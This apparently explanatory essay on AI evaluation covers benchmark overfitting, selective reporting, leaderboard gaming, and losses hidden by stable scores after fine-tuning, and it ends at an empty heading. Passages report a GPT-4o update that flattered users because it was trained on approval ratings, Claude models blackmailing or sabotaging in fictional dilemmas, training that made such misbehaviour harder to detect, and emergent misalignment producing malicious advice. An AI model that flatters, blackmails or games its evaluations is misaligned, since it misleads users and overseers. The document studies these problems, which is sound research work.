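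Real correlations are lower and leave more room. If scores on an untested ability have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the typical error in predicting them from a tested ability is

15 × √(1 − r²)

At Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, the ordinary error is about 10 points, though this calculation is rough because Epoch AI's figure compares ranks. At a correlation of 0.95, the error is still almost 5 points. The imaginary model's twelve-point fall in translation, described in the first section, would be only slightly larger than the ordinary error at the median correlation.

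An index would also move in the wrong direction, because that model's estimated general capability would go up as its tested scores rose from 70 to 78. If the translation benchmark had the same difficulty and slope as the others, the formula would predict a translation score of 78, but the real score was 58.

The likely causes of the general factor don't offer much protection against regressions in untested abilities either. Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's size almost unchanged, so a factor that reflects size wouldn't show what the training changed. In Epoch AI's contingent world, scores rise together because developers work on many abilities at once, which a developer who trains for only three is no longer doing. The deep world is more reassuring because scores depend on a shared ability. Improving it would help everywhere, and damaging it would probably lower the tested scores too.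 If abilities usually decline together during fine-tuning, as some evidence suggests, a drop in a small suite's scores could indicate losses in abilities it doesn't test.

To support the third step of the argument as it applies to new versions of a model, researchers would need to compare changes in scores. The correlations from Epoch AI, Krakauer and Kearns all compare levels. Researchers could test many models on a wide range of abilities before and after fine-tuning, then correlate the changes in the scores developers track with the changes in the rest. They could also use ADeLe's item ratings, so that the list of abilities wouldn't depend on how a particular group of models happens to differ.

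The general factor is more useful for choosing between unrelated models than between versions of the same model. A translation agency with no translation scores could sensibly choose a model with an ECI of 150 over one with an ECI of 130, because a 20-point gap probably outweighs most differences in specific skills. If the agency is choosing between two versions of the same model with ECIs of 150 and 151, it needs to test their translations.

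## How training towards a few scores weakens their meaning

If a new version of a model rises from 150 to 151 on a capability index, the extra point may come from training aimed at the index's benchmarks. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) quotes both versions.

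The original wording of Goodhart's law is more exact. For benchmarks, the regularity is that models with higher scores tend to be more capable. The law predicts that this link will weaken once developers work to raise the scores, but not that the models will get worse or that the scores will become worthless.

### What a higher score consists of

A simple equation shows how the link weakens:

score = general ability + test-specific skill + noise

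General ability here means whatever also helps on other tests of the same capability and in real use. Test-specific skill, such as skill at eliminating wrong options, helps only on this test or ones very like it. Noise is luck in how a run goes and in which items are in the test. Real scores don't add up this neatly, partly because they stop at 100%, but the equation is close enough to show what goes wrong.

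Training on a score rewards any change that raises it. If the imaginary developer in the first section gains eight points in mathematics, six of those points might come from general ability, or only one might. Training can also raise the noise term, because the model may learn chance patterns in one set of items, such as the longest option being correct more often than usual, and the developer may stop at the checkpoint where the score happened to peak.

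Choosing the best of many versions raises all three terms without any further training. If the terms vary independently and follow a bell curve, each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to how much it varies between versions:

expected rise in one term = winner's lead × (variance of that term / variance of the score)

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model whose scores vary because of general ability (standard deviation of 2 points), test-specific skill (1 point) and noise (2 points). The highest-scoring version will score about 4.6 points above the average. Roughly 2 of those points come from general ability, 2 from noise and half a point from test-specific skill. The points from noise disappear when someone repeats the test on new items.

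Selection therefore helps, but less as the candidates become more alike. If general ability varies by only half a point, the winner still leads by 3.5 points, and general ability accounts for less than 0.2 of those points.

Model rankings become unreliable when developers prepare for a test to different degrees and nobody outside knows by how much. If test-specific skill added ten points to every model's score, all the scores would be too high but the order would stay the same. Comparisons between an old version of a model and a new one are unreliable for the same reason if the developer prepared only the new one for the test.

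### Leaked items, practice and selection

People often use "training to the test" for three different practices. They differ in what happens to the gain when someone changes the test:

| Practice | What the developer does | Gain on new items of the same kind | Gain on a different kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Trains on the test's own items or close copies, often by accident | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
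| Practice on the task | Trains on other items of the same kind | Stays | Only the general ability stays |
| Selection | Tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score | Loses the part due to luck | Only the general ability stays |

Leakage is hard to rule out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work that searching the training data for exact copies misses paraphrased items and datasets derived from a benchmark. It distinguishes these cases from repeated queries to the same held-out test, where information about the test reaches the model through the evaluator. Keeping the items secret prevents leakage, but developers can still select models using only their scores.

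In practice the categories overlap. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3, two families of open models, chose their pretraining data by trying different mixtures and comparing benchmark results. They selected the data by score, and the data they selected probably gave the models better practice.

### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025, first posted in 2024) measured how much practice affects benchmark scores. The study tested 56 base models, which have had only pretraining, on MMLU and GSM8K. Among models trained with the same amount of compute, those released after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Around that time, developers had started adding instructions and question-and-answer material to their pretraining data.

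The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that leaked items produced the original lead. ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense) are normally run without showing the model the answer options. The tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. In this form, newer models had no real lead on either benchmark. When the researchers listed the options in the style of MMLU, a lead of 11 to 12 points appeared. When they removed the options from MMLU, the lead there almost vanished. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know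 more.

The practice didn't erase the real difference between small and large models. Scores still rose steadily with computing power, which accounted for nearly all the remaining variation. These models are now old, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but an outsider comparing today's models usually knows just as little about how each one was prepared.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the check into a general method. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

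This result strengthens the case for a general factor. The first principal component explained 70% of the variation in ordinary scores and 86% after equal practice, so some apparent specialised ability probably comes from unequal preparation.

The method measures what a model could do after practice, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. That suits a company that plans to fine-tune the model it picks, but a translation agency that uses a model without fine-tuning it needs the ordinary score. Giving two versions of a model equal practice could also conceal a regression. If fine-tuning had made the model's translation skill harder to call up and a little practice restored it, the old and new versions would score the same. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test. They also point out that many benchmarks no longer come with training data and that some companies don't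 easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. The largest models they tested had 14 billion weights.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a method that needs no training data. They first train the model on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer, so the researchers never supply the other answers. To check that models weren't just adapting to particular questions, they trained models on half of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same.

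Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions reportedly led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, and Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task.

The base model saw only one correct answer during the practice, which makes it more likely that the practice brought out something it could already do. It may still have caught up by learning the same skill, because the practice was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, kept their lead, so equal practice doesn't erase every difference between a model and its fine-tuned descendants.

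The choice of practice data also affects scores. When Wang and Heckel tried the older method on one small model, the model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which dataset they used. Two testers who each gave every model the same practice could still get different results if they chose different datasets.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one, and its scores on 20 benchmarks move up or down by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the five best results, those results will be accurate but will show an average gain of about 2.4 points.

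Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded which benchmarks 11 leading developers cited when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were cited by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. A buyer comparing two announcements would often have found few benchmarks in common.

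Developers also labelled the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created.

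Doubts about a benchmark's quality didn't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that published research directly contradicted. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

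We would expect this pattern if developers picked flattering results, but it doesn't prove that they did. Baack and colleagues couldn't see the results that companies left out. Their collection includes models that generate images, sound and video, which need different tests, and new benchmarks for agents were spreading during the year. The collection also excludes model cards, the longer technical documents where companies tend to report safety results. The announcements still matter because the public and many customers see them first.

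### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena was the best-known leaderboard of 2025. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. The site turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes

chance that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million of these contests. They found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw none from academic laboratories.

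To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, a difference due entirely to noise, yet four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

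The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of any advantage would have been real. New votes after release would also gradually remove the effect of luck from the score, but not the effect of any skill specific to pleasing the site's visitors.

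Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the 30% mixture and 49.9% for the 70% mixture. Their MMLU scores, in the same order, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve them.

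Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because there is little reason to expect practice in chatting to improve academic knowledge. A test of chat quality with questions from outside the Arena would have separated general ability from Arena-specific skill much better.

The researchers also found that a test can leak even if it gets new questions every day. Of the questions that one company received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. A company with more models on the site collects more of these questions.

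The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than others. Anyone could repeat the identical-copies experiment, so it doesn't depend on their motives.

### Approval as both target and test

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 looked good before release partly because OpenAI judged it by something close to what it had trained the model to do. OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In the trial before release, the company looked at the same kind of ratings, among other measures. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in that trial whether or not it had become more helpful.

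OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the only warning came from expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. Nobody flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made that research part of its pre-release checks.

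The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably contributed because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction, so it can miss harm that flattery may do later.

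The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. Testers' vague unease would now count for more, which seems right, since training had inflated the other evidence about sycophancy but not their impressions.

### Training on test-like dilemmas

Anthropic ran a more controlled comparison on its Claude models. It used a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The score is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to reduce it.

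The obvious first approach was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

The problem was almost solved as measured by the test, but training on dilemmas similar to the test's didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. In terms of the equation, the training improved the test-specific part and left the general part nearly unchanged.

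A very different dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI, which faces no dilemma itself, gives a thoughtful answer. A model trained on only 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the original test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better on the broader audit.

The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character, misbehaviour rose to 19%. They think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning along with the right answers, but they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. The experiments come from one company, and most used its small and medium-sized models.

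Anthropic has some evidence from released models too. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

### When gains carry over

Developers still have reason to use targets. Benchmarks are fairly cheap and quick to run, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers can run them throughout training to check frequently how a model is doing and find its weaknesses. Without targets, a team would have to rely on impressions, which are slow to collect and easily biased by what the team hopes to see.

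Practising for a test can also be good preparation for real use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a similar approach for text, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10%.

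Image recognition is the best historical example. Model rankings on ImageNet held on a rebuilt test set and, in several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, on other image benchmarks. Years of targeting ImageNet may have inflated the scores without making the rankings meaningless, perhaps because everyone was preparing for the same test with much the same data. Developers of language models use different and often secret data, so targeting is more likely to distort their models' rankings.

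Gains are most likely to carry over when the target closely resembles the intended use. Skill at multiple-choice questions is what a company selling exam practice needs, but it is an artefact if the buyer wants a research assistant. Kutasov and colleagues make the same distinction for behaviour, and consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting round a model's safeguards, but not when the test is a sample of a much broader problem.

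Varied training data also helps. In another Anthropic experiment, adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chat exercises made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the exercises never required the tools. When a model is trained in many settings, learning the quirks of any one of them helps it less.

A developer can estimate how much has carried over with a second test of the same ability, one that played no part in training or in choosing the version:

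carry-over = gain on the second test / gain on the target

If the imaginary developer's mathematics score rises by eight points on the target test and six on a fresh test of similar difficulty, the carry-over is 0.75. If the second gain is only one point, most of the improvement was specific to the target test or was luck. The second test must be large enough to distinguish a gain of a few points from noise, and it stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose between versions.

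## How losses hide behind stable scores

A fresh test can show whether fine-tuning has damaged an ability, but the total score may barely move even when many answers have changed. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 256 medical exam questions, then tested it on four unrelated benchmarks of science, common sense and arithmetic. On average, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

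Anyone with the item-level results can find losses like these, but not losses in abilities that no benchmark covers. The best evidence on those unmeasured losses comes from CapTrack, a study by Thede and colleagues that tests models far more widely than usual.

### Counting the items lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues count the items a model loses separately from those it gains, and use F for the lost items as a share of the whole test. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) had already defined this measure for updates to classifiers and called it the negative flip rate.

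Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model scores 80% both before and after fine-tuning:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The net change is zero and F is 12%. Cho and colleagues instead report retention, the share of previously correct answers that stay correct. Here it is 680 out of 800, or 85%. If a company had checked the old version's answers and built a product on the correct ones, 15% of those answers would now be wrong.

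### Lucky guesses

Some of the 120 losses may be guesses that happened to be right the first time. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. For each lucky guess there should then be k − 1 unlucky ones. If a is the model's accuracy, the share of items it gets right by luck is

x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

With 200 wrong answers and four options, about 67 of the 800 right answers were luck. A lucky guess counts as a loss if the model gets the item wrong after training, so the expected share of false losses is

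F_chance = (1 − a_pre) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

In the example this is 0.2 / 3 × 0.2, or about 1.3%. Subtracting it from 12% leaves about 10.7%. The formula for false gains gives the same value, so the correction lowers both counts equally and the net change stays at zero.

The correction is probably too small for a model that knows most of the answers. It multiplies the number of lucky guesses by the model's overall error rate, 20%, but the items a model guesses at are the ones it is most likely to get wrong next time. If the model still doesn't know those 67 answers after training and guesses at random again, it will miss three quarters of them, producing 50 false losses instead of 13 and leaving a corrected F of 7%. But a model that repeats its old guesses produces no false losses. The formula is easy to apply to published results because it needs only the two accuracy scores and the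 number of options, but these inputs don't show whether a model guessed again or repeated its old guesses.

### Answers that change without any training

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. If it gets a question right with probability q each time, the chance that it is right on the first run and wrong on the second is q(1 − q). That is 25% for a question the model gets right half the time, and about 5% for one it gets right 95% of the time.

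*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied this kind of noise using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the spread of q across items fits a simple curve. Under that curve, the average of q(1 − q) is half of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, so the average is 8% for a model with 80% accuracy. Running the unchanged model twice on the imaginary benchmark would therefore produce about 80 losses and 80 gains, so two thirds of the 120 losses could be noise.

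Some models are much steadier than that. Harmon and colleagues tested INTELLECT-2, which they think training had left largely unchanged, and found corrected losses of 1.3% and gains of 1.4%, even though they sampled the answers with some randomness. The noise in their set-up can't have been much greater than these figures for this model, though it may have been for weaker ones. A tester can measure the noise directly by running the old version twice and counting the changes.

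Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights with less numerical precision to save memory. This slightly changes its answers, even though the model learns nothing new. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that compressing Qwen2.5-7B changed 6.37% of its decisions when it chose the better of two answers. Accuracy moved by only 0.07 percentage points, because 94 decisions changed in one direction and 96 in the other.

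Gains and losses can balance this closely even though a model with 80% accuracy has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that models tend to be more confident when they are right, so a small disturbance changes a smaller share of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Suppose it changes 2.5% of the 800 right answers and 25% of the 200 wrong ones. The model loses 20 right answers. Of the 50 wrong answers that change, a third would become correct by chance, and in practice the share is usually higher. If it is 40%, the model gains 20 right answers and its score stays the same.

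Most of these changes affect close calls. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), questions on which the original model put less than 70% probability on its top answer made up 16.3% of one test but accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the type of compression. Losing an answer is less serious when the model gave it only slightly more probability than the alternatives.

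Fine-tuning does more than disturb a model at random, so the losses it causes may be more severe than random ones, and they often outnumber the gains. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small Gemma model trained to plan the use of software tools. On a test of 100 general multiple-choice questions, the model missed 21 that it had answered correctly before training and correctly answered 4 that it had missed. Its score fell from 84% to 67%, so anyone who ran the test would have noticed. Balanced losses and gains are harder to interpret, because they can come from noise or from training that taught the model some skills while damaging others.

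### Nearly 30 models before and after training

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to almost 30 combinations of a model and a training stage, using 12 public benchmarks. They concluded that forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and far less than earlier research on training models for one task after another had suggested. Their results still vary widely. The percentages here are shares of all items, after the correction for guessing:

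| Model | Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning on an existing reasoning model | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| LIMO (32B) | A small amount of reasoning data | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (32B) | Learning to follow instructions | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (7B) | Further pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Math (7B) | Further pretraining on mathematics | 12.9% | 6.3% |
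| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | A large amount of coding data | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | A large amount of mathematics data | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Larger models usually forgot a little less. Models trained heavily on one subject tended to forget the most, while those trained on a broader mix forgot less. But Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained how heavy training affected models that could already follow instructions.

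The total for Qwen2.5 Instruct combines very different changes. The model lost 4.5% of items and gained 15.9% in mathematics, but lost 15.2% and gained 3.0% in the category that Harmon and colleagues call culture. That category consists of only two sets of BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so it is a poor measure of culture in general. Still, a buyer who saw only the modest overall gain would not know that the model had become much worse at these puzzles.

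On logic items, Qwen2.5 Coder lost 9.5% and gained 9.7%, so the losses and gains nearly cancelled out in the category's average. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in this model when they compared average scores, but a moderate amount when they counted individual items.

Some of the largest losses are partly failures to answer in the required format. Answers had to be the letter of the chosen option, but some models trained on code gave a number when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside Python code. OpenMath2 was trained on mathematics, yet it lost 17.1% of multiple-choice mathematics items and gained only 6.9%, which suggests a similar problem. Harmon and colleagues also found that models given further pretraining on code seemed to forget much more when the prompt contained no worked examples.

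*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models trained to reason in Greek. The models still had almost all the abilities they appeared to have forgotten. Their common-sense scores fell because of the answer format, and general ability held steady in two of the three model families and fell by 3.2 points in Greek in the third. The only real loss was in their ability to follow the required format.

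A user may not care whether a model chose the wrong answer or wrote the right one in the wrong place, because software that expects a letter will fail in either case if it receives a block of Python. But the difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust the model's knowledge of medical treatments.

### How small a loss a score can reveal

The total score is also uncertain, so a real decline can pass for chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that evaluators should treat a benchmark as an experiment and report the precision of its results. Suppose two models have the same true accuracy of 80%, and a tester gives each one a different random set of 500 questions. In 95% of such comparisons, the difference between their scores will be smaller than

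1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 5.0 percentage points

A new version that scores four points lower may therefore be no worse than the old one.

Giving both versions the same questions helps, because neither can then benefit from an easier set. Only the items whose result changes contribute to the difference. If d is the share of items that change in either direction, and the two versions are equally good, the margin becomes

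1.96 × √(d / 500)

If 10% of items change, the margin is about 2.8 points. The developer gets a much more sensitive test without writing any new questions. Wang's rule of thumb for typical pairs of models implies that about 16% of items change at this level of accuracy, which gives a margin of 3.5 points. Two versions of one model often differ on fewer items than a typical pair does.

Sizeable losses can go undetected even with the narrower margin. If fine-tuning lowers accuracy by three points and 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, a 500-item test will miss the loss more than 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss, the developer would need about 7,850 items, which few benchmarks have.

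Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of the noise. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per question, the difference between the runs was 1.7 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio to 3.5. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, comparing models on the same questions and averaging the results reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

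Running a model several times on the same questions doesn't show whether the result would hold for other questions of the same kind. Wang criticises evaluators who report only the variation between such runs, because this ignores how much the result depends on which questions happened to be chosen.

Breaking a score down by subject can reveal losses that gains in other subjects offset, but the subject scores are less precise. If the 500 items are split equally among ten subjects, each has only 50, and the margin of error grows from 2.8 points to 8.8. Even if no subject has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change, and that chance rises with the number of subjects checked.

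A margin of error can't reveal the 120 losses and 120 gains in the earlier example. The difference in accuracy is exactly zero, and it would still be zero on a benchmark a hundred times larger with the same proportions. Finding those losses and gains requires counting the answers that changed, which a test of the average doesn't do.

### Abilities outside the usual tests

Item counts don't measure skills that the items don't test. The most striking example in CapTrack is an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that Thede and colleagues trained on legal data. Its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, while its scores on two standard tests barely changed. CapTrack reports changes relative to the original score, so a 16.4% fall would take a score of 80 to about 67.

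The training also brought little measurable benefit in law. On LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, the model's score changed by less than 1% under every training method in the study. Thede and colleagues point out that public benchmarks may only partly reflect what the training was for.

CapTrack divides a model's behaviour into three groups:

- What the model can do when someone prompts it well. This covers knowledge, reasoning, use of information in the prompt, faithfulness to evidence, and whether these hold up when the wording, subject or language changes.
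- What it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much information it gives, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
- How reliably it carries out instructions. The tests cover explicit constraints, output formats, software tools, long documents, citations and commitments made earlier in a conversation.

Thede and colleagues used 28 existing benchmarks and adapted some of them. To test formatting, for instance, they required answers to mathematics problems in a strict machine-readable format. To test how a model handles an incomplete request, they cut the question off the end of a long prompt.

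The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. All seven could already follow instructions, as is usual when a company adapts someone else's model. The researchers trained them on either legal or medical data, mixed with general material. Supervised fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half from the chosen field, and DPO used 126,000 pairs of answers, 40% from the field. Some models received both kinds of training in sequence.

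### What the models lost

Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage. These are the average changes for each family after supervised fine-tuning on legal data:

| Ability or behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | Stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Attempting an incomplete request | Unaffected | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Covering the main points of an answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
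| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Qwen's steady scores in this table don't extend to other languages. Llama and Qwen accounted for most of the multilingual losses, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Llama's multilingual score fell by as much as 29.4%. A developer who chose Qwen for its steady English scores could still end up with a model that works poorly for foreign customers.

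Llama and Gemma also got worse at keeping track of earlier instructions in a conversation, by 16.6% and 10.2%. The losses of the imaginary model in the first section are therefore realistic. It lost 12 points in translation (a relative fall of 17%) and 10 in keeping to instructions through a long conversation (14%). The evidence on conversations is weaker than that on languages, because it comes from only 235 test conversations and a language model judged the replies.

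Most other abilities declined less. The models became only slightly worse at using information in the prompt and staying faithful to evidence, and their work with long documents was mostly stable. Citations, however, became 4.6% to 8.2% worse in all three families. The models still formatted citations correctly but more often cited the wrong sources, which a program checking only the format would miss.

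DPO did much less damage. It largely preserved knowledge, and Llama's reasoning fell by 1.2%, compared with 8.2% after supervised fine-tuning. But multilingual scores fell by about 9%, and Llama became 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, it often reversed part of the damage. For example, Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

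The main experiments alone can't show that the training method caused this difference, because supervised fine-tuning also used different data and a learning rate five times as high. When Thede and colleagues matched the learning rate, amount of data and mix of subjects, the average loss was 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 2.7% with DPO. One likely reason is that DPO's training objective compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, while supervised fine-tuning rewards only imitation of the examples. The team also tried a reinforcement learning method on three models, and the average loss was about 4%.

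The overall average alone would again have hidden much of this. Some models had almost no average change across the whole suite but large losses in robustness, default behaviour or long conversations. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports a similarly uneven pattern in models trained to predict human behaviour. GSM8K scores fell significantly in six of eight models, by 25 points in the smallest Qwen model and 12 in the largest, while average scores on cognitive and language tasks stayed within 2 points of the original.

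CapTrack also provides evidence missing from the argument from a general factor, because Thede and colleagues correlated changes in different abilities instead of their levels. The median correlation strength was 0.21, and only 5% of pairs were strongly related, whereas Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmark rankings was 0.73. The two medians aren't fully comparable, since measurement noise weakens correlations between small changes, and CapTrack includes matters of style that nobody would expect to change with reasoning ability. But a stable score in one ability was clearly a poor guide to changes in another.

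Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behavior even more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions with malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, which a coding benchmark would not have revealed.

### Shorter answers

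The largest changes reported in CapTrack are often the hardest to classify as losses. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma's answers 39.3% less verbose, which might please a lawyer who wants a quick answer. Thede and colleagues accept that brevity can help in some fields and hurt in open-ended conversation.

The coverage measure, which is the share of a reference answer's individual claims that appear in the model's answer, helps separate style from substance. Llama's answers became 35.8% less verbose but covered only 14.1% less. If verbosity measures length, the shorter answers contained about a third more of the required information per word (0.859 / 0.642 ≈ 1.34), though this estimate is rough because the two measures used different prompts. Most of the lost text seems to have been padding, but some useful information was lost too.

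If a model leaves out information but gives a full answer when asked, its default has changed, and a line in the prompt may be enough to change it back. The loss is more serious if the model can't give a full answer even when asked. Thede and colleagues found that many models with large changes in default behaviour still performed well when prompted appropriately. But most people don't know what a model has left out, so they won't know to ask for it.

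The 54.9% fall in Gemma's willingness to attempt an incomplete request is also ambiguous. The prompt in that test no longer contained a question. Pointing this out would be more useful than inventing a question and answering it, but a flat refusal would be less useful than either a short explanation or a sensible guess. The measure counts how often the model attempts a response, so a fall doesn't by itself show that the model became less helpful.

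Improvements in these scores need the same caution. After DPO, Llama's coverage rose from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it, but Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent recoveries may be superficial, for example because the model has started padding its answers again.

### Why the two studies sound so different

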